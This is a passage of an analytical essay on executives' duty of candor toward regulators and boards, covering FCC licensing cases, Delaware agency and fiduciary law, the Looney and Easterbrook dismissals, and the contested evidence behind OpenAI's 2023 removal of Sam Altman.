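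RKO's silence also occurred in the Boston case, not in front of the people deciding the other two cases. Mikva sent both of those back so that each station could argue for different treatment, perhaps based on its own broadcasting record. RKO could not dispute the finding of lack of candor again, but the FCC had to decide how much weight to give it for each license. Mikva accepted that the finding might be "inconsistent with a licensee holding a license anywhere", but the FCC had to explain why if it reached that conclusion.

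### Mistakes without intent

KSKQ, a noncommercial radio station in Ashland, Oregon, filed an incomplete ownership report in November 2021. Two people who opposed its license renewal complained about its reports, and the station filed a corrected one the following February. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the FCC found no sign that the station had meant to deceive it. The agency imposed no fine over the report and cautioned the station to be more diligent. The $5,000 that KSKQ agreed to pay was for broadcasting advertisements, which noncommercial stations may not do.

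WOKO's offense also concerned ownership reports, as do some of the questions in El Paso, where one report named the cousin as the owner before the FCC had approved the sale. The cases differ in the evidence of intent. WOKO repeated its falsehood for years and backed it with testimony. In El Paso, the FCC staff see a possible motive, hiding who controlled the stations, and a series of changing explanations. KSKQ filed one incomplete report and completed it within three months.

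The FCC can hold a station responsible for a false statement even if the station did not intend to deceive. CommLawCenter, a law-firm blog, describes a station that wrongly certified that it had put all its public records online on time. FCC staff found no evidence that the station had tried to mislead them, but refused to accept administrative oversight as an excuse.

### Whether the company can survive the person

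A company that owns a station can answer a charge of dishonesty by removing the people responsible. The FCC has acknowledged that this often works better than hoping an individual offender will reform. But it is wary of owners who try to avoid penalties by selling. While the Boston case was pending, General Tire proposed to distribute RKO's shares to its own 45,000 shareholders. The FCC refused to consider the plan, and Mikva agreed, because owners who can always sell at a profit have little reason to obey the rules.

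The FCC made an exception in March 2026, when it allowed a woman convicted of income tax evasion to transfer her interests in several Wyoming radio stations to her former husband, according to the Broadcast Law Blog's *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026). He had played no part in the crime, and she received nothing in return and left the industry. Her offense did not involve misleading the FCC, but the case shows that the agency can exclude a person and still keep a station on the air.

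A finding can also count against a person at other companies. In El Paso, the FCC staff asked the judge to decide, even if the sale fell through, whether the cousin was fit to hold a license, because she might apply for other American stations.

### Brown's criticism

In *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees* (1957), the Yale law professor Ralph Brown accepted that the FCC had the power to demand candor but objected to how people used it. Companies competing for a license had a strong incentive to attack each other's character, and they dug up remote and far-fetched accusations. Brown also criticized the FCC's questions about radical political associations.

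Brown imagined an applicant whose rivals accuse him of having mismanaged a bankrupt business during the Great Depression. When he gives a confused account of those complicated, long-past events, they also accuse him of lacking candor. The argument over his answers can keep the original charge under consideration even if it has nothing to do with running a radio station. Brown thought that unless the applicant had plainly shown a willingness to deceive, the FCC should ask whether the underlying facts were relevant or material.

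*RKO* partly supports his view. In 1977 Community called lack of candor "the darkest blot" on RKO's record. The next year Community merged with another of RKO's rivals, and the two agreed to buy the Boston station from RKO if the FCC found RKO fit to hold the license. They therefore stood to gain if the FCC overlooked the conduct Community had condemned.

But Community's original accusations were true. An agency that relies on applicants to report on themselves needs outsiders to tell it when applicants fail to do so, and competitors have the strongest incentive to look. Brown's own survey also suggests that the FCC did not disqualify people over trivia. Most of the deceptions he found concerned financing, control of the station or experience in broadcasting, and the agency had rarely acted on immaterial ones.

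*Calumet Broadcasting Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* is a harder case for the FCC's defenders. A court applied *WOKO* to a company president who kept changing his account of who had been with him at a meeting. That seems like the kind of quarrel Brown had in mind, but the meeting was allegedly about a transfer of the company's shares, and the FCC had good reason to ask about ownership.

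The requirement of intent now gives Brown's imaginary applicant some protection, because a poor memory is not an attempt to deceive. The FCC also demands evidence from accusers. In the KSKQ case it rejected a long list of unsupported allegations, but it acted when one of the same objectors supplied recordings of eleven announcements, nine of which broke the rules. But sorting good accusations from bad took years. KSKQ applied for renewal in September 2021 and was still waiting in March 2026, and the RKO litigation had lasted more than fifteen years when Mikva sent part of it back. Brown's criticism is therefore more convincing about the cost and delay of these cases than about who loses a license.

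### The British and American standards compared

Once the FCC has proof of intent, it can act over a less important fact than the FCA can.

| | FCA | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Misleading the regulator, the firm or its auditors can breach the integrity rule | Rule 1.17 prohibits false statements of material fact to the FCC |
| Silence | Firms and senior managers must volunteer what the regulator would reasonably expect to be told | Applicants must report significant changes; rule 1.17 also covers omissions that make a statement misleading |
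| State of mind | Dishonesty or recklessness for lack of integrity; carelessness can breach the duty of openness | Intent to deceive for misrepresentation or lack of candor; a careless written statement can breach rule 1.17 |
| Materiality | What the regulator would reasonably expect to know | Facts material to the matter before the FCC, although *WOKO* allows it to refuse a license over a deception that made no difference |
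| Whose conduct counts | The firm's and the individual's, under separate rules | The license holder's or applicant's; a company answers for its officers |
| Sanction | A fine, or a ban on the person from some or all regulated roles | Refusal or loss of a license, or a fine; the FCC also lists up to five years in prison for criminal false statements |

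## What a chief executive must tell the board

Nearly all chief executives answer to a board, though most never need the FCA's approval or a license from the FCC. What they must tell the board is set mainly by private law, which governs dealings between people and companies. Delaware law matters most in the United States because so many large companies are incorporated there.

### The agent's duty to inform

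An agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control. A real estate agent who learns that a buyer would pay more has to tell the seller, even if the seller never thought to ask. A chief executive is an agent of the company and reports to its board, and so has a similar duty to volunteer information.

Judges often take the wording of the duty from the *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of American case law, as Laster (2023) does in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. An agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want those facts or if they bear on the agent's work. The duty does not cover facts that the agent cannot reveal without breaking a superior duty to someone else.

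A chief executive's duty to inform the board is close to the FCA's rule that senior managers must volunteer what a regulator would reasonably expect to hear. But a board can adjust the duty by giving instructions. The directors of an AI company could tell the chief executive to report every failed safety test, or only those that engineers could not fix within a week. If the chief executive then kept a failure quiet, there would be less dispute about whether it should have been reported.

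Officers, the senior executives who run a company, do not have to pay damages every time they break this duty. Laster cites a 2010 Delaware case, *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner*, in which the judge held that officers must disclose material information to their superiors or the board, but are liable only if they fail to do so through gross negligence or disloyalty. An officer who makes an honest oversight may still lose the board's confidence, even if a court would not hold them liable.

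Officers are also fiduciaries. In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court expressly held for the first time that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, according to Potter Anderson's piece of the same name. Those duties are loyalty and care (Kaufer and Radell, *Standards of Review; Officer Fiduciary Duties; and Shareholder Ratification*, 2009). In a commentary, the law firm Allen Matkins objects that officers, unlike directors, are agents, so their duties should come from agency law. But that would hardly excuse a secretive chief executive, because the explicit duty to inform comes from agency law.

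### A pay proposal the board did not hear about

In 2015 John Haley was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, and led its merger negotiations with Willis, an insurance broker. His board knew he would run the combined company and probably earn more. Investors disliked the terms, and Towers' shares fell nearly 9 percent the day the companies announced them. That September, with shareholder approval in doubt, ValueAct, an investment firm that owned about a tenth of Willis, gave Haley a three-page pay proposal. The proposal compared the roughly $24 million in shares he could have earned over his last three years at Towers with more than $140 million over three years at the merged company.

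According to shareholders who later sued, Haley did not tell the board about it. In November he negotiated an increase in the special dividend for Towers' shareholders, from $4.87 to $10 a share. The plaintiffs alleged that he had sought only the minimum that would get the merger approved, because he wanted the pay. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, thought the dividend should be at least $13.44.

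Haley's side replied that the proposal bound nobody and that the directors already knew about his conflict of interest. A lower court agreed and dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Valihura (2020) wrote for the majority in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* that information is material to a board if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" when they make decisions. The directors expected Haley to get a raise, but a nearly fivefold one could have deepened his conflict while they were relying on him to renegotiate. The chair of the compensation committee had testified that he would have wanted to know about the proposal. Haley had involved the company's head of benefits, but that did not count as telling the board.

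Valihura stressed that the court was not finding that Haley had put his own interests first, only that the shareholders would have a case if their allegations were true. Justice Vaughn, one of the five judges, dissented. He accepted the same legal principles, including the definition of materiality, but thought that the three-page proposal added nothing important to what the directors knew, and that the committee chair's testimony was too vague to show otherwise.

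Under Delaware law, a board may let a conflicted chief executive negotiate, provided the directors know about the conflict and monitor it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Regarding Director’s Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020) treats the Haley decision as a warning to err on the side of disclosure. That seems right for a case like Haley's, where telling the board would have taken a few minutes.

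### Reporting problems upward

The McDonald's ruling of January 2023 came in a lawsuit by shareholders against David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources. They alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that Delaware law imposed a duty of oversight only on directors.

Laster disagreed. Since a 1996 case called *Caremark*, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about the company. They must also respond to red flags, meaning signs of wrongdoing. Laster held that officers owe both duties within their own areas, partly because part-time directors depend on what full-time managers tell them. Under his ruling, officers must deal with red flags or report them upward, and a chief executive's area is the whole company. Delaware law allows directors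 to rely in good faith on officers' reports, so an officer who hides a problem may be liable for it even if the directors are not.

Shareholders who sue an officer over this duty must show bad faith, such as consciously ignoring warnings. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Laster recognized that a board might think discipline or dismissal was enough. He doubted that an officer would keep the job for long after telling the directors that gathering information for them was not part of it.

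Laster assumed the allegations were true when he let the claim against Fairhurst proceed. The court dismissed the lawsuit on March 1, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). One reason was that the shareholders had not shown why they, rather than the board, should control the company's claims. The court never held a trial on what Fairhurst had done.

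### Nonprofit boards

These Delaware cases concerned companies with shareholders, but the duty to inform also applies in organizations without them. A charity's chief executive is also an agent who reports to a board, and the directors need information for the same reasons.

An organization's purpose affects which facts are material. Aprill and colleagues point out that OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. If a fact is material when it matters to the directors' decisions, a skipped safety review could be material to such a board even if it had no effect on profits.

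The duty is harder to enforce at a nonprofit, which has no shareholders who could sue. The board itself can sue, and a state attorney general can usually step in to protect charitable assets. But a board that thinks its chief executive has misled it is more likely to dismiss the executive than to go to court.

### Bernard Looney at BP

In 2022, the board of the British company BP reviewed chief executive Bernard Looney's personal relationships with colleagues, a matter first raised that May. According to Compliance Week, the review found no breach of the company's code of conduct. The board asked Looney for assurances about his past relationships and future behavior, and he gave them in July. In September 2023, he told BP that he had not been fully transparent in those assurances, and resigned.

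After a three-month review (Key Facts Energy, *Former bp boss to forfeit £32.4m package*, 2023), BP's board concluded that its former chief executive, Looney, had "knowingly misled" it by giving inaccurate and incomplete assurances (BP, *Remuneration for former CEO*, 2023). The board called this serious misconduct and dismissed him without notice on December 13, cutting short his twelve-month notice period. *BP Focuses on Misleading Statements, Not Relationships* (Newman, 2023) observes that the company based its decision on the misleading statements rather than on inappropriate relationships.

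BP said Looney lost up to £32.4 million, assuming he would have met every performance target. He automatically forfeited 87 percent of that when he resigned and lost another 10 percent when he was dismissed. BP took back the remaining 3 percent from pay it had already awarded, including half of his 2022 cash bonus. The board's finding therefore directly cost him at most about £4.2 million, though he had resigned over the same assurances. BP later put the total closer to £28.8 million, according to Energy Voice.

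In a September statement that Newman quotes, BP said Looney accepted that he had not given details of all his relationships and should have disclosed more. The statement did not say he accepted that he had knowingly misled the board, which BP concluded three months later. Fortune (2023) could not immediately reach his representative for comment on the dismissal. BP imposed the losses under its own pay policy, so it did not need a settlement with him.

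### Steve Easterbrook at McDonald's

In October 2019 the McDonald's board learned that its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, was in a relationship with an employee, which company policy prohibited. The board ordered outside lawyers to investigate and two weeks later dismissed him "without cause". He kept much of his severance package in exchange for agreeing not to comment on the company or work for a competitor, according to Restaurant Business.

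McDonald's sued its former chief executive the following August, accusing him of lying to cover up sexual relationships with employees (Reuters, *McDonald's ex-CEO pays $105 million to settle lawsuit over relationships with employees*, 2021). Kowitt, in *Former McDonald's CEO pays back $105 million to settle lawsuit* (2021), calls suing a former chief executive a highly unusual step for a company.

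McDonald's and Easterbrook settled in December 2021, and he returned shares and cash worth more than $105 million. McDonald's (2021) said he would have forfeited them if he had told the truth when he left, because the board would have dismissed him for cause. He apologized for having "failed at times to uphold McDonald's values" and to fulfill some of his responsibilities. His published apology did not mention lying, and the settlement ended the case before a court could decide whether he had lied.

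Easterbrook had been more forthcoming about Fairhurst, a colleague and close friend. According to documents in the Fairhurst case, he told the board's audit committee in December 2018 about an earlier incident of harassment by Fairhurst that nobody had reported to the compliance department. He also recommended that Fairhurst keep his job and lose half his bonus, and the committee agreed. Directors who had heard him volunteer bad news about a friend may have been more willing to believe what he told them about himself.

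### Friendly boards and the price of silence

Chief executives can have good reasons to keep information from the board even when they have done nothing wrong. Adams and Ferreira explain why in a 2007 model of "friendly boards". In the model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, who decides how much to tell it. Well-informed directors give better advice, which the chief executive wants, but they are also better able to spot and overrule decisions that do not serve the shareholders.

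A more independent board monitors more closely, so a chief executive has more to lose by being open with it. If the board monitors too closely, the chief executive stops sharing information, and the directors can no longer give good advice. Shareholders may therefore do better with a friendly board that monitors less, because the chief executive will tell it more.

Punishing silence offers another way to get the information. Suppose that better advice is worth *A* to the chief executive and that the closer control that comes with openness costs them *C*. If they stay silent, there is a probability *p* that the board finds out and imposes a penalty *F*. A purely self-interested chief executive will speak up if

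*A* + *pF* > *C*.

If *A* is 2 and *C* is 5, the penalty for silence must exceed 6 when the chance of discovery is one in two, and 30 when it is one in ten. Boards can therefore encourage candor by making silence easier to detect as well as by punishing it more. Sharpe's proposal to give directors direct access to staff would help them detect it.

The Easterbrook settlement looks like a weak deterrent to lying. If McDonald's was right that the truth would have cost him the same $105 million in 2019, the settlement only took back what he would have lost by being honest. A chief executive who cared only about money would then do better to lie, because there is always some chance that the board will never find out. To deter this, the penalty for concealment has to be larger than the penalty for the concealed conduct. Looney's position may have been different, since BP's first review had found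 no breach of its code. A full answer in 2022 might have done him less harm than the incomplete one did, although nobody outside the boardroom can know.

The same reasoning suggests that boards should not punish a chief executive as harshly for reporting a failed product as for hiding it, because doing so raises *C* and reduces candor. Boards do take pay away for failings other than deceiving them. BusinessLIVE's *BP denies £32m payout to ex-CEO Bernard Looney over ‘serious misconduct’* (2023) reports that Wells Fargo took $41 million in stock awards from its chief executive, John Stumpf, in 2016 after a scandal over sales practices. That may be fair, but executives who expect to lose their pay over a scandal have less reason to report it early.

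Adams and Ferreira's model fits business decisions better than personal misconduct. A chief executive planning an acquisition may want the directors' advice, but one who is hiding an affair probably does not. In that case *A*, the value of the advice, is close to zero, and the penalty is the only real reason to disclose.

### A board's verdict and a regulator's

BP's directors reached their finding about Looney without having to convince a judge, whereas Staley could make the FCA prove its case before a tribunal. A board can also dismiss a chief executive without proving deceit, as OpenAI's board did, although it may have to pay what the contract promises.

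A low threshold of proof makes sense for a board, which cannot spend years deciding whether to believe its chief executive. But the directors who accuse a chief executive of misleading them also judge the accusation, and they may blame the chief executive for something they should have noticed themselves.

Boards can be too lenient as well. Directors may prefer a quick, quiet departure to a long dispute, and they can describe the departure in whatever way suits the company. When Easterbrook left McDonald's, its press release mentioned poor judgment and a consensual relationship with an employee. A company considering hiring him that winter would have found no public accusation that he had lied to the board.

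BP's harsh verdict on Looney does not prevent another company from appointing him chief executive. The FCA would treat his dismissal as relevant if he applied for a controlled role in British finance, but an employer elsewhere could ignore it.

The SEC imposed a wider restriction on Easterbrook. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* notes that the company's response to the harassment allegations led to an SEC enforcement action. In January 2023 the SEC found that Easterbrook had misled investors about the circumstances of his departure. Without admitting or denying the findings, he accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

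## The evidence behind OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board did not publish the evidence for its conclusion when it dismissed Sam Altman. Much of that evidence came out two and a half years later, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's charitable purpose, and asked the court to remove both men. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and several people who had taken part in Altman's dismissal testified before the jury.

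The witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them, so their testimony deserves more weight than an interview would. But Musk's lawyers had their own reasons for seeking it, and nearly every witness had money or a reputation at stake.

### The announcement and Altman's answer

OpenAI announced on November 17, 2023, that Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process". The directors' only accusation concerned his candor. They said they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company, but thanked him for his many contributions. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said they had "utmost confidence" in her. Brockman lost his position as board chairman, but the directors expected him to stay at the company.

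Altman testified that the decision blindsided him. Quartz (2026) reported that he called it an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman, testified by video that there was "no single cause". The directors had spoken among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). How convincing that pattern is depends on the individual episodes, several of which Toner and others have described.

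### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner, then a board member, testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media rather than from the company's leaders, the Daily Journal reported. She found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. Toner said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being very informed. The experience led her to believe that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

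Toner knows first-hand when and how she heard about ChatGPT, but her view of Altman's motives is an inference from that and her other experiences on the board.

Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). Asked if she had raised concerns about Altman internally, she said there had been "a couple of instances". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence calls for caution. But she was friendly enough with Altman to text him the day he was dismissed that she hoped he was okay, and her account matches that of Toner, who has no such tie to Musk.

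OpenAI's side has argued that ChatGPT's launch looked minor at the time. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after Altman's return, and Larry Summers, another new director, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought to tell the directors, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that they weren't told.

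### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. In a podcast interview in May 2024, not under oath, Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Fortune (2024) noted that Toner's remarks on their own could be played down as sour grapes from the ringleader of a failed coup, but gave them more credence because two other people had recently made damaging accusations. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and the actress Scarlett Johansson was in a dispute with OpenAI over a chatbot's voice. Neither complaint is much evidence about Toner's claims, because neither concerned what Altman had told his directors.

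Altman testified in 2026 that he had never received any money from the fund, Lopatto reported. He had temporarily been its general partner, the party that controls an investment fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI. He also confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

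Altman's explanation and Toner's complaint could both be true. He may have earned nothing from the fund and had a sensible reason for holding it, yet still not have told the directors that he held it.

### Safety reviews and model releases

On the same podcast, Toner alleged that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. One of these was the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before release.

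The former directors were also worried about the deployment of GPT-4 in India, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had tried out an early version of the model before the deployment safety board approved it. The release would support the directors' charge that Altman lacked candor only if he knew about it and failed to tell them.

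Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety reviews. She said in recorded testimony that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays this exchange from The Verge's coverage.

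Murati knows first-hand what Altman told her, but the lawyers are the best witnesses to what they had advised. The episode seems to appear in a memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote for the board in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. The memo does not corroborate Murati's account, because Sutskever got the story from her and never asked Kwon about it. When lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

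Altman allegedly made the false statement to a colleague who worked under him, not to a director. Murati's wider complaint also concerned his treatment of colleagues. She described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he had undermined her and set executives against one another. She answered "Not always" when asked if she had found him candid by the fall of 2023.

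Altman told the jury that he did not agree with testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center, published a paper with two colleagues that compared OpenAI unfavorably with its rival Anthropic. Altman objected. Toner said on the podcast that he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether they needed to fire him by then.

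Sutskever also disliked the paper. He testified that he had found it a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed Toner's position with Altman, and at least once supported asking her to leave. This suggests that an honest colleague could have wanted her gone, but it does not settle whether Altman was honest in how he sought her removal. Toner was not present for everything he said to the other directors, so on that point she relies on what they told her.

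In March 2024 Altman apologized for his part in the dispute with a former board member, whom he did not name. He said he had believed she was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the situation with more grace and care, but he did not say that he had lied to anyone.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever began his 52-page memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He confirmed under oath that this had been his view and that he had thought Altman should be dismissed.

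Sutskever wrote the memo after talking with the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo only to those three, in an email that would disappear after they read it. He feared a leak and thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

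Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the stories. One story alleged that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, so it reached the directors at third hand at best. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He said he "fully believed" what Murati was giving him and had not thought to speak to the other people the memo named.

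Sutskever had direct knowledge of some of what the memo described. He testified that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and he regarded that as lying. Other parts of the memo had little to do with honesty. One was a complaint about weak management. Before leaving to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and the memo faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, which Sutskever himself thought unfair.

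Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). Someone building a case is likely to notice whatever supports it. The memo did recommend that the directors talk to other people, including two senior researchers, but Sutskever did not know whether they had.

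He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. But when a lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety review episode, he said no.

His financial interests probably did not tempt him to exaggerate in court. By May 2026 his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, Reuters reported, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both were reasons to go easy on the company and its chief executive. But he now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

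### The staff revolt and Altman's return

The directors had expected Murati to lead OpenAI through the transition, but she pressed them for a fuller explanation and began working to bring Altman back. She testified that, despite her complaints, she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and that without him the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Within days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

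Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal either way. But more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. The letter demanded that the whole board resign.

In a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true but did not think these were among them, and he signed the letter himself.

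Sutskever also said publicly at the time that he regretted his part in the board's actions. In 2026 he said he had changed sides to try to save the company. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* treats his testimony as a defense of his actions. Regret of this kind is about what the dismissal did to OpenAI, so he could feel it without retracting anything he had written about Altman.

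During the same weekend, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the idea, and said the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. Toner disputes this and says the talks had nothing to do with the rest of what happened, according to thezvi's *OpenAI*, a newsletter commentary on the case. Sutskever's account weighs against the suspicion that the directors had another motive for removing Altman, because he places the talks after the dismissal and says he opposed a merger despite having argued for the removal.

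Altman was back five days after the board dismissed him. The employees' letter showed how badly they wanted him to return, but few could have known what he had told the directors. The board had given them no examples, and Sutskever had shown the memo to nobody at OpenAI outside the board, except possibly Murati. Many may have signed mainly because they feared for the company.

Murati repeated in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Toner, however, testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realizing that she was the wind.

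### The WilmerHale review

The independent review that Taylor had promised began on December 8, 2023, when a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the former board and Altman led to his removal. It concluded that the November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners.

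WilmerHale also criticized the directors for removing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

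These findings do not fully support either side. An accurate account of the directors' reasons shows that they were not using candor as a pretext, but they could have sincerely believed that Altman was misleading them and been mistaken. OpenAI published no finding on whether he had misled them about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or anything else. The conclusion that his conduct did not require the board to dismiss him also leaves open whether it had good reason to.

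The finding about product safety need not conflict with what Toner said about safety processes or what TechCrunch reported about India, because a director can believe that a product is safe enough and still object to being misinformed about how the company checked it. The board's description of its review is harder to reconcile with the findings. The process was "deliberative", as the directors claimed, in the sense that they had discussed Altman's conduct among themselves and with Sutskever, but they did not put the allegations to Altman, who was best placed to rebut them.

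After the review, the board expressed its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It also added three directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which is the kind of independent channel Sharpe recommends.

The special committee's members had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but he could not judge the integrity of the investigation because by then he was too far removed from it.

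### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* article "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" that WilmerHale had produced no written report. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the special committee, which is consistent with the lawyers delivering their conclusions orally. Clients sometimes prefer this because a written report can leak or become evidence in a lawsuit. Without a written report, outsiders have only OpenAI's summary and cannot see how the lawyers weighed each allegation.

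Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever, Amodei and other OpenAI staff, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which the future of humanity might depend.

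Amodei's notes matter because he wrote from his own experience of working closely with Altman at OpenAI. But he now leads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Sutskever leads another. Notes made at the time are usually more reliable than memories years later, but they are still one person's account of a conflict, and the people who kept them were already unhappy with Altman.

The article also looked beyond Altman's dealings with the board. The podcast discussion *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) covers how he has presented OpenAI's products to investors, regulators and world leaders. The 2023 directors had complained only about his communications with the board.

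### Altman's defense at trial

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said, "I believe so," and then changed his answer to yes. Molo asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied. He also said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

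According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Molo's team relied on testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, and on older criticism from Altman's career. OpenAI's lawyers portrayed the lawsuit as an attempt to damage a competitor. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI for himself and had once suggested that control might pass to his children after his death. If true, this is a reason to suspect Musk's motives, but it has no bearing on what Altman told his directors five or six years later.

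Taylor's testimony was more relevant. He told the court that Altman has been forthright with the present board, which Taylor chairs. Like Toner, Taylor has dealt with Altman directly as a director, but he joined the board only after the dismissal and has no first-hand knowledge of how Altman treated the earlier directors. Altman may also have changed his habits after losing his job over them. Both Taylor and Toner have a stake in the question, since Taylor's board has publicly backed Altman and Toner's removed him. Taylor can also vouch for Altman's candor only on matters he has found out about.

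Others at OpenAI have defended Altman's character outside court. In a post that thezvi quotes, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, accepted that there was plenty to criticize, as with any significant leader, but objected to the "tawdry, extreme stuff" people were willing to believe. He expected history to show that Altman was "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". The post gives a colleague's general opinion and does not address the episodes Toner described.

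### What the jury decided

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the case depended on "who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026), but the jurors ultimately did not have to decide whom to believe.

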